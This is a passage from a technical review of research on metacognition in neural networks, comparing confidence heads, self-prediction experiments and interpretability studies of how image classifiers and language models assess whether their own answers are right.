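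A defender of confidence heads can point out that their training targets come from the classifier's own performance. If the classifier does badly on moles with hair across them, the head can learn that this classifier is likely to get such moles wrong, even if other classifiers handle them well. Langland-Hassan's proposal about animals requires only that an animal judge difficulty through its own attempt. But an outsider could learn about the same weakness from a list of images and the classifier's answers, without looking inside the classifier.

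An input-only baseline would help settle this. A researcher would train a separate network from scratch to predict, from the images alone, whether the classifier is right, using the same record of its successes and failures that the head learned from. If this network predicts the classifier's errors as well as the head does, the head gains nothing from the activations. In principle, a large enough separate network could always match the head, because an ordinary classifier's answer is a fixed function of the image, so both networks must be trained on the same amount of data.

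Another control uses a second classifier. Suppose classifiers A and B learn from the same images but start from different random weights, and each misdiagnoses 20 of 100 moles. They share 14 of these errors, which leaves six moles that only A gets wrong and six that only B gets wrong. A score that reflects only general difficulty has no reason to put A's six errors below B's six, so its AUROC for A's answers on these 12 moles should be about 0.5. A head that tracks A should do better. The researcher can also attach a new head to B and train it to predict A's errors. If that head does as well as A's own, then A's activations provide no privileged access. (Moving the old head without retraining it would prove little, since B's activations may encode the same information in a different arrangement.)

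Corbière and colleagues ran neither control. They compared ConfidNet with the top probability and two other uncertainty estimates. But one step in their training comes close to an input-only baseline. After training the head on the frozen classifier's activations, they copied the layers that produce those activations and retrained the copy to predict confidence. The final head therefore receives the image through this copy and no longer uses the activations that produced the answer. On CIFAR-100, the retraining raised the score for finding errors from 72.7% to 73.7%, so direct access to the classifier's activations does not seem essential to ConfidNet's performance. However, the copy starts out identical to the classifier and changes only slowly, so it may keep much of the same information, and a separate network trained from scratch might do worse.

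Disturbing the classifier while keeping the image the same is a more direct test, because image difficulty then cannot explain any change. Webb and colleagues did this, though their purpose was to imitate experiments on the brain. When they added random noise to the first layer of their network, it became less accurate but more confident. When they reduced that layer's activations to 1% of their normal size, the network still classified images fairly well, but its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The confidence head had apparently learned which activations went with errors in the undisturbed network, and what it had learned no longer applied once the network was disturbed.

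This result alone does not show that the head monitors nothing. Magnetic pulses to the visual cortex also make people less accurate and more confident, and nobody concludes that people lack metacognition. Nelson and Narens would count both cases as distorted monitoring. Still, the experiment removes a reason to trust a head, because users would want a monitor to detect a fault inside the network.

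Confidence heads have also been less accurate than the early papers suggested. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared many confidence scores, including ConfidNet and the branch by DeVries and Taylor, on ordinary images and several kinds of altered images. The classifier's top probability performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that none of the advanced scores it tested consistently beat that baseline across medical datasets.

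Jaeger and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons could mislead. First, researchers had often tested whether confidence heads could spot images from outside the training data, which is a different task from finding the classifier's errors. Second, a method that changes the classifier also changes which answers are wrong. If it adds obvious mistakes, the classifier gets worse, but the method can still have a high AUROC because those mistakes are easy to detect. The second problem affects DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch, which changes the classifier during training, but not ConfidNet, which leaves the classifier frozen.

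### Neighbors, self-models and error rates

Some newer work compares each new image with the images the network was trained on. *Machine metacognition improves classification performance and uncertainty quantification* describes a classifier trained on 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. For each new lesion, the method takes the activations just before the final layer, finds the training images with the most similar activations, and measures how consistent those images are. If the classifier outputs "melanoma, 97%" but eight of the ten nearest training images are benign, those images give a reason for doubt that is missing from the confidence score.

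The researchers compared predictions from the softmax outputs, the neighborhood measures, and both together. Using both substantially improved the detection of melanomas, especially where the classifier had made an error with high confidence. This comes close to the test of independence, because the neighborhood measures added something to a model that already had the softmax outputs. It probably helps that the method uses the training images again when it assesses an answer, while a classifier keeps only what it has stored in its weights. But the result may not hold for every measure of this kind. Trust Score, an earlier method based on distances to neighboring examples, did worse than the top probability on CIFAR-10 in the experiments by Corbière and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.885 against 0.915. It is also unclear whether the neighborhood measures are self-specific, since neighborhoods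 in another network's activations might expose the same errors.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an artificial agent with a self-model, a component that helps produce its confidence. Removing the self-model left the agent's accuracy largely unchanged but reduced the AUROC of its confidence to chance. The paper compares this to blindsight, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds, because we should expect removing the part that carries a confidence signal to destroy confidence. Pasquali and colleagues chose not to cut the link between their two networks for this reason. The agent does seem to use its self-model for confidence, but in one case a linear probe on the agent's shared workspace, from which the self-model gets its information, predicted success better than the self-model did. The self-model was therefore losing available information about the agent's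 performance.

A system can also learn about its own reliability without reading any activations. In *Learning a metacognition for object perception*, Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020) built MetaGen, a model that receives only the list of objects that a vision system reports in each of several views of a scene. MetaGen assumes that objects do not vanish between views. If the system reports a cone in all three views, a cylinder in two and a sphere in one, the scene probably contains just a cone and a cylinder, which means the system missed the cylinder once and wrongly reported a sphere. From many such scenes, and without being given the right answers, MetaGen estimates how often the system misses each kind of object and how often it reports one that is not there.

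MetaGen then uses these error rates to correct the system's reports. Across 35,000 simulated vision systems, it identified the contents of a scene correctly 85.6% of the time. A rule that accepted any object reported in more than half of the views scored 80.3%, and a version of MetaGen with fixed error rates scored 80.7%, so most of the gain came from learning the rates. The simulated errors were simple and random, and real vision systems may fail in less regular ways.

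Unlike the confidence heads, MetaGen contains an explicit model of the system it monitors, as Nelson and Narens require, and it changes the primary decision. But it has no privileged access, because anyone with the same reports and the same assumption about objects could calculate the same rates. ConfidNet has access to the classifier's activations, but it has no explicit model of the classifier and cannot change its answer.

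## Do models trained to predict their own accuracy learn about themselves?

An image classifier can output only classes, so it needs an added network to assess its answers. A language model can be asked about its answers, so engineers can use the same network to produce answers and assess them.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried this in two ways with models from the AI company Anthropic. One measure, P(True), assesses an answer that the model has already given. The researchers show the model a question and its own proposed answer, such as "George Washington" for the first US president, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples improved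 the calibration more than the AUROC. On tasks with short answers, it also helped to show the model five answers that it had sampled for the same question. If four of the five agree, anyone who reads the prompt, including the model, can see how consistent the model's answers are.

The case that P(True) is about the model itself is weak. Kadavath and colleagues describe it as a question about the world, and they note that their models cannot distinguish words they wrote from words someone else wrote. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares such judgments with the log-probability of the answer, which is in effect the test of independence.

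The other measure, P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", predicts success from the question alone, before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training target for that question was in effect 20/30, or 67%. They then attached a confidence head and trained it along with the rest of the model to predict these targets. The target measures how often the model answers correctly, which is not quite the same as whether it knows the answer. Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 would be right about 75% of the time by picking at random.

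These are the AUROC figures for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters:

| Test questions | Head trained on trivia only | Head trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over to other tasks, but unevenly. P(IK) also changed with the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The head had therefore learned more than a list of hard questions. But a person who read the same prompt would also have raised her forecast of the model's accuracy, and Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the head might be learning how hard a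 question is in general.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, used similar training to find out what the resulting score follows. They took ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and gave them multiple-choice questions to answer without any written reasoning. This format lets a researcher read the probability of every option directly from the logits. The accuracy of a model on a question is then the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency is

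consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ is the entropy of their probabilities. Consistency is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when every option is equally likely.

| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the other three | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
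| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy H is 0.168 and log 4 is 1.386, so consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88. The formula doesn't depend on which option is correct, so a confidence score that follows consistency will be as high when the model gives 0.97 to a wrong answer as when it gives 0.97 to the right one.

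The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, MedMCQA, which covers medicine, and a program that generated arithmetic problems. Counting versions with 4 and 10 answer options separately, there were five datasets. Yax and colleagues held out whole topics for testing. For example, a model trained on surgery and pharmacology was tested on ophthalmology. In arithmetic, they held out easy multiplication, which is much closer to the training topics because those included easy addition and harder multiplication.

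The researchers placed a linear probe at the end of each network and used a technique called LoRA to add small sets of adjustable weights inside it. They trained both to predict the original model's accuracy. The adjusted copy could no longer answer questions, so its score could not influence an answer.

Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right. These percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy on the test questions (r = 0.04). After training, the researchers used a probe instead of stated percentages. The correlation between the probe's output and accuracy averaged 0.73, and it was higher than before for every model on every dataset. Because the researchers both trained the models and switched to a probe, the increase does not measure the effect of training alone.

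What the score followed depended on the questions. These are the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test questions | Position of the probe | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | End of the network | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | End of the network | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | Middle of the network | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic | Middle of the network | 0.86 | 0.88 |

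On the medical questions, confidence was high where the model was firmly right, but also on many questions where it was firmly wrong. Confidence never fell below 25%, which is chance level with four options, even when the model gave the correct option a probability close to zero.

The training target makes this a reasonable solution. Suppose a probe can detect only that the model will give some option a probability of 97%, and that option is correct on 80% of such questions. The probe minimizes its squared error by predicting the average accuracy, 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.78. It then predicts 78% for every such question, including the 20% that the model gets wrong.

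The pattern held on average across the ten models. With the probe at the end, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the academic and medical datasets, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic. Errors might just be easy to predict in arithmetic, so Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on the academic and medical questions. The predictions of models trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. Liu and colleagues consider it unresolved whether metacognitive skills in language models are general or specific to a task. In this experiment, only the tracking of consistency generalized, and consistency does not distinguish firm errors from knowledge.

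Yax and colleagues also measured how close in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the more the score resembled consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. They measured distance with only one embedding model, a network that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings.

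Changes in the score during training support the same conclusion. On the academic and medical datasets, the score at first tracked consistency even on the training questions. It later tracked accuracy on those questions almost perfectly, but still tracked consistency on the held-out topics. The models had apparently learned which particular questions they get wrong.

A probe at the end of the network may pick up consistency simply because the final activations determine the logits, which in turn determine consistency. To check this, the researchers retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but consistency's advantage over accuracy on academic and medical questions was as large as before. On arithmetic, accuracy's advantage shrank to 0.02. So the score does not depend on reading the finished logits. It may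 still depend on an early form of the same decision, since the activations halfway through could already indicate how concentrated the answer will be.

### First-person and third-person metacognition

Yax and colleagues call the tracking of consistency a form of first-person metacognition, because the model reads out a property of its own internal state. They compare the tracking of accuracy to third-person metacognition, because the model learns from a record of its results, as an outside observer could.

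Consistency summarizes the answer probabilities, so a score that tracks it fails the independence test for the same reason a rescaled softmax does. A score that tracks accuracy passes the test because it can separate consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones. But the information it adds seems to come from the record of past results, and an outsider with that record might predict the model's accuracy just as well.

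The label "first-person" is also stronger than the experiment supports. Anyone who can run a model can measure its consistency. The model would have privileged access only if it could predict its own consistency from the question better than another model could. Yax and colleagues did not train one model to predict another, so they did not test this.

They suggest that a model may be unable to detect its firm errors from its internal state, because it can learn a falsehood from its training data as firmly as a truth. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. A linear probe trained to decode the correct option from a model's activations was right more often than the model was, so the activations behind some wrong answers contain information that favors the right one. However, the researchers trained separate probes for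 each dataset, and Yax and colleagues found that scores can follow accuracy on questions close to the training data. Neither result shows that a model can recognize firm errors on unfamiliar topics.

People may have the same limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in perceptual judgments followed their self-consistency (the probability of giving the same answer again) more closely than their accuracy. This measure of self-consistency is related to the entropy measure but not identical to it.

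### Can another model predict the errors as well?

Jameson and colleagues tested people for privileged access by asking others to predict what those people would recognize. Researchers can do the same with language models by having a second model predict the first one's accuracy, and they can give both models exactly the same training record.

Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different training text. They looked at the trivia questions that only one model answered correctly.

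| | Questions only A got right (650) | Questions only B got right (826) |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Average P(IK) from B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model's score was 5 to 7 points higher on the questions that it alone could answer, a gap that the questions' general difficulty does not explain. But each model had trained on its own results, so the gap could come from that training and not from any special access to itself. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained both models on the same results. The two models predicted A's results equally well (AUROC 0.863), but B predicted its own results better than A did (0.872 versus 0.846). The researchers call these findings mixed but encouraging.

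*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger advantage, but its models predicted behavior instead of correctness. In a typical task, a model predicted the second character of what it would write if asked to complete a given sentence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap.

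Another experiment changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from a different model, without any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorized record of its old behavior, its predictions would have matched the old behavior more often than the new.

The advantage did not extend to every task. When predicting whether Llama would change its answer if asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. When predicting features of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review, the models did no better than always guessing the most common result.

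*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models in *Looking Inward* needed fine-tuning before they showed clear signs of introspection. It also controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are, since a model may otherwise seem to have special access to itself only because the model it is compared with is very different. The paper found no introspection about knowledge of language with this control, although *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes this as a result about smaller models.

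Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter definition of introspection: a process must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. In their tests, models judged their own temperature setting no better than they judged another model's. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) adds that an outside model can infer the temperature from the prompt and the generated text. However, temperature is a hard case for self-knowledge because it acts only after the network has finished its computation, so its only trace is in the words already selected. A model's failure to sense it is therefore weak evidence about access to signals that the activations do carry, such as consistency.

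Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison for correctness in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. When given both the question and the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. When given only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

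Those two percentages are weak evidence, because a predictor that always expected Llama to succeed would be right about 78% of the time. If neither model improves on that, we can't tell from the comparison which has better access. Other results in the paper are stronger evidence that much of this skill is general. An 8-billion-parameter network trained on the results of eight different models predicted the correctness of Gemma3-27B's answers with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.811 for the same network trained only on Gemma's results. These networks transferred well to new models but less well to new datasets, much like the accuracy tracking that Yax and colleagues found.

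Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared predictions of a model's accuracy based on its activations with predictions based only on the question. They recorded the activations of six models at the end of each trivia question, before any answer. For each model, they averaged the activations over the questions it went on to answer correctly and over those it got wrong, then scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. For the question-only predictions, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of each question's text, using the same record of right and wrong answers.

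The outsider did slightly better on new trivia questions, but the activations beat the best alternative on other factual topics, by 5 to 18 AUROC points on which country a city is in and by 10 to 22 points on the birth years of notable people. No method could predict success on math word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's competence that the question's text lacks. But their outsider lacked the information a language model has about which facts are obscure. A probe on a second language model's activations would be a fairer comparison, because it might detect general difficulty just as well.

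### Predicting an answer and predicting whether it is right

| What the predictor has to predict | The model itself | The outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Whether model A answers trivia correctly | AUROC 0.863 | Model B: 0.863 |
| Whether model B answers trivia correctly | AUROC 0.872 | Model A: 0.846 |
| Whether Llama answers MMLU questions correctly | 77.6% | Qwen: 78.2% |
| A feature of Llama's short output | 48.5% | GPT-4o: 31.8% |
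| Whether Llama changes its answer when challenged | 74.5% | GPT-4o: 76.5% |

A model's advantage in predicting itself is largest when the prediction requires only its own answer. Suppose Llama would answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. To predict that its answer starts with S, Llama can compute the answer, while GPT-4o has to estimate what Llama would write. To predict whether the answer is right, a model also needs the true capital, which Llama does not reliably produce if it answers "Sydney". Binder and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that correctness depends on a truth the model cannot directly access. This also explains why Qwen did better when Xiao and colleagues supplied the answers, because once both models have the answer, the advantage goes to the one that can correctly identify more capitals.

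If this is right, a model should have an advantage in predicting its own consistency, which depends only on its answers. The closest evidence is in *Looking Inward*. If a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% probability that the second character of its answer is "a". On such a task, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities was 23.0 points before training. It fell to 8.7 points after Llama was trained to predict itself, but only to 21.3 after it was trained to predict another model. The training examples contained only the most likely output, so they gave no direct information about how probability was distributed across outputs. The effect was weaker for Llama on other features.

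Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves by computing an answer internally and then computing a property of it. They think confidence could arise similarly, if a model forms a distribution over answers and converts the probabilities into a phrase such as "I'm 80% confident". This confidence would be self-specific, because another model would form a different distribution. It would not be independent, because it would come from the strength of the decision. It also would not require self-representation, because a model could predict its answer just by working on the question.

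A direct test would train a second model to predict the first model's consistency on unfamiliar topics, controlling for how similar the two models' answers are. If the second model did as well as the first, then even consistency would be something another model can predict from the question. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which studies whether models can report low-level signals in their own activations, proposes a comparable test and states that its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without fine-tuning.

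## What does a language model draw on when it states its confidence?

A language model's stated confidence may come from its answer probabilities, as Binder and colleagues suggested. It could also come from a separate assessment of the answer, or from a tendency to write high numbers that is largely unrelated to either. Kumaran and colleagues investigated this by changing activations inside a language model while it rated its own answers.

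A language model might assess its answer only when the prompt requests a confidence rating (the just-in-time hypothesis), or it might form the assessment while processing the answer and store it for later (cached retrieval). The stored assessment could be a summary of the answer's log-probability or something richer.

### Following the signal through Gemma 3 27B

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, first answered several thousand trivia questions and got about 77% of them right. In a new run, each prompt contained a question, Gemma's own answer, a newline (the token for a line break), a list of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. Gemma gave its rating immediately after the colon, without writing out any reasoning. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

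The order of the prompt matters because activations at one token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. At the newline after the answer, the request for a confidence rating has not yet appeared. If an activation there affects the rating in a way that is specific to confidence, the model must have computed something relevant before the request.

The researchers first tested this with steering. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and over 25 it had rated "No chance", and used the difference between the two averages as the direction for high confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding this direction to the activations at the newline raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the same method worked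 best in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the newline.

Steering shows that an activation can influence the rating, but not that it normally does. The researchers therefore used four other interventions.

| Intervention | What the researchers did | Result at the newline | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Erased the answer's content from the input, then restored the original activation at one position | Recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence | The position carries enough information to restore part of the rating |
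| Ablation | Replaced the activation at one position with an average over 100 other answers | Partly disrupted the ratings | The rating normally depends on this position |
| Swapping | Inserted the activation from a different question | Moved the rating toward that question's rating | The position carries confidence, not just the content of the answer |
| Attention blocking | Stopped one position from taking information from another | Changed about 20% of the ratings | Information passes from the answer through the newline to the final colon |

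In the patching experiment, erasing the answer pushed Gemma's ratings down to the lowest category. Restoring the newline's activation at layer 25 brought back about a quarter of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's brought back none. Restoring the final colon's activation in late layers brought back nearly all of it, as expected, because that activation directly produces the rating. Since recovery at the newline was only partial, information may also reach the rating by other routes. Kumaran and colleagues restored only one activation in one layer while the effects of the erasure continued to spread everywhere else, and they describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism rather than the only one.

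Swapping in an activation from another question might disrupt the model whatever the activation contains, so the experiment needs a control. For the same highly rated answers, the researchers swapped in activations from other highly rated answers and, separately, from low-rated ones. Only the activations from low-rated answers lowered the rating much, and the effect was largest at layer 26. Each swap used questions and answers of similar length, so length does not explain the difference.

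In attention-blocking tests, information appears to pass from the answer to the newline, and from there to the final colon several layers later. The tests used a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Preventing the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, mainly in layers 22 to 28. Preventing the final colon from attending to the newline changed about 21%, mainly in layers 30 to 36. Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did, which counts against the just-in-time hypothesis.

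The path was harder to find with the longer prompt, which listed ten categories. Blocking the final colon's access to the newline had no effect, probably because information could also reach the colon through the more than a hundred tokens of instructions. When the researchers blocked every later token's access to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they left only the newline's access intact, 40% changed. With the longer prompt, the newline therefore passes on much of the information, but far from all of it.

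An intervention can also produce activations that never occur naturally, and the model may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to confidence. Kumaran and colleagues report that their changes stayed within the natural range, but in their own figures the stronger steering falls slightly outside it. Its similarity to the original activations is 0.992 to 0.994, while the natural range starts at 0.998. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because equally large changes at the token after the newline did not affect the ratings.

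A more substantial doubt is whether the stored assessment is "automatic", as Kumaran and colleagues describe it. The prompt begins with an introduction to a question and an answer that the model gave earlier. Although this introduction doesn't include a request for a rating, it may already lead the model to make an assessment that it would not make when simply answering a question.

### Other models and other questions

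The newline played the same role when Gemma rated its confidence with a number from 0 to 100 instead of a category, and when Gemma answered mathematics problems from BigMath (40% correct) and multiple-choice questions from MMLU (77% correct). It also played this role in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, although steering had weaker effects there.

Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping at the newline affected its ratings, but ablation did not. Probes found information about its confidence throughout the written reasoning, increasing toward the end, so the final colon could presumably get this information from the reasoning when it was missing from the newline. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". When swaps worked, they mostly raised low ratings rather than lowering high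 ones. The same happened with Gemma on MMLU, where high ratings also dominated.

Kumaran and colleagues varied the type of rating but not small details of wording within each type. They did not test, for example, whether an instruction to sound uncertain changes the stored signal or only the words the model produces from it.

### What log-probability leaves out

To find out what the stored signal contains, the researchers tried to predict Gemma's ratings from six summaries of the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last token. Together these explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Activations at the newline explained a further 38%.

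The 38% depends on how the researchers fitted the probe. In another analysis, with a different setting for the penalty on large weights, newline activations explained about 75% of the variance. The comparison also favors the activations because they are an intermediate step in computing the rating. A second rating from Gemma is a better benchmark for the log-probabilities. When Gemma rated the same answers under a prompt arranged differently, one set of ratings explained about 40% of the variance in the other, which is still much more than the 10% explained by the log-probabilities.

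Kumaran and colleagues infer that verbal confidence comes from a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, as in Fleming and Daw's model. The position just before the answer, which they call the answer colon, produces the logits for the answer's first token. They argue that if confidence were a readout of the signal behind the decision, changing the activation there should change the rating. Steering, patching and ablation there had no effect on the rating, and probes found only a weak trace of the later rating.

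This null result covers only the activation at the answer colon, which produces just the first token of an answer. In a longer answer, activations at the answer tokens produce the rest, and the newline gets its information from those same activations. The answer is already in the text when Gemma rates it, so the model could also estimate the answer's strength afresh while processing it, without using the answer colon's activation. That estimate would be a new computation, but it would not necessarily involve any new evidence.

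The result may also be specific to open questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the same position in the same model on multiple-choice questions, where Gemma processes every option before it answers. The activations at that position did represent confidence, and both log-probability and verbal confidence seemed to partly reflect this representation. Activations just before the options contained almost no trace of it. In this setting, the information for the rating exists before the model answers, which fits a shared source for both measures better than an evaluation of a finished answer.

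Language models have a usable first-order signal. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had vision-capable models make simple two-way choices, such as which of two patches had higher contrast. Even among images that were equally hard but differed in irrelevant details, a larger gap between the two answers' logits went with a higher chance of being right. The gap also showed the X-pattern known from Kepecs's rats. These tests measured logits, so they don't show whether a model's words convey this signal.

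### Does the extra variance concern correctness?

A confidence rating can differ from log-probability without containing any more information about whether the answer is right. Suppose a model's rating is the sum of two unrelated scores, one based on log-probability (variance 1) and one based on how formal the question sounds (variance 9). Log-probability then explains 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the variance in the ratings. A probe on activations that contain both scores could explain nearly all of the rest, but the formality score is unrelated to whether the answer is right, so it would only make the rating worse.

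Gemma's ratings were slightly worse than mean log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75), so the extra variance in the ratings did not make them better at predicting correctness overall. This does not refute the second-order account, because a second evaluation can be noisy.

Yet the ratings track correctness better than the formality example would suggest. With 77% of answers right, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between log-probability and correctness, if the scores follow bell curves. The 10% figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.32 between log-probability and the ratings. If the ratings were related to correctness only through log-probability, their correlation with correctness would be about 0.37 × 0.32, or 0.12, and their AUROC would be about 0.58. Their observed AUROC is 0.71, which suggests that the ratings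 carry some information about correctness that log-probability lacks. This calculation is rough because it assumes linear relationships, and log-probabilities are often badly skewed.

Even so, the additional information may not come from rechecking the facts. A model might split its probability between "the Ottoman Empire" and "Ottoman Turkey", giving each a low log-probability even though it strongly favors the underlying answer. A rating that ignored the phrasing would predict correctness better than log-probability on such questions, while still tracking how strongly the model favors its answer. To rule this out, a researcher could add up the probabilities of all the phrasings that mean the same thing, then test whether the rating predicts correctness better than this total.

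Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the problem, because each answer is a single letter. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested four models, including Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, on difficult multiple-choice questions. Log-probability predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, while the models' verbal ratings, given in ten categories, had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65. When he used both to predict correctness, the verbal ratings typically uniquely accounted for only about 2% of the explained variance. After he removed everything the ratings shared with log-probability, what remained predicted correctness at close to chance but still predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer.

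This is the most direct evidence on independence, and it goes against the second-order reading. A model can compute its rating separately, with its own location and timing, and still add almost no information about whether the answer is right. The open trivia questions may be an exception, but the evidence for this depends on a baseline that phrasing distorts.

The experiments at the newline also do not establish whether a model's confidence depends on information specific to that model. Each model rated its own answers, which it received as text. Another model given the same question and answer might make a similar estimate of how well they fit, and Kadavath and colleagues found that their models could not distinguish their own words from someone else's.

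### A preference for the model's own answer

Replacing a model's answer before the model rates it can show what the rating responds to. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, did this with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered questions and then rated their answers from 0 to 99. The researchers measured how far each model leaned toward high confidence by subtracting the average logit of six low ratings from the average logit of six high ones. They then replaced wrong answers with the correct ones and selected the cases in which this lowered the measure sharply.

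In one case, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The table shows the replacements for that question and the average change over all the selected questions.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
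| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

The measure started at about 10, so every replacement removed most of the model's lean toward high ratings. The true answer preserved no more of that lean than "board game" did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence depends on what it has answered, largely regardless of whether the answer is true.

The selection of cases weakens this conclusion. The researchers kept only questions on which the correct answer lowered confidence, so a lack of sensitivity to truth is partly built into the sample. On other questions the correct answer raised confidence, and none of the ten components most responsible for that rise were among the ten most responsible for the drop. The results also fit a simple first-order account, in which the confidence rating follows the strength of each answer. The model favored "architect" over all four replacements,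 so such a rating would fall in every case.

Zhao and colleagues also searched for the circuit, meaning the components and connections, that produces the high ratings. They considered about 528,000 connections in Qwen. Keeping only the 3,000 most important preserved roughly 70% or more of the effect, and removing them eliminated 75 to 79% of the measure on two sets of questions. The strongest components in Qwen were mostly in layers 24 to 35 of 36, and the components were much the same for trivia and academic questions. The circuit that retrieved the answer was largely different, and only three of its ten strongest components were also among the ten strongest for confidence.

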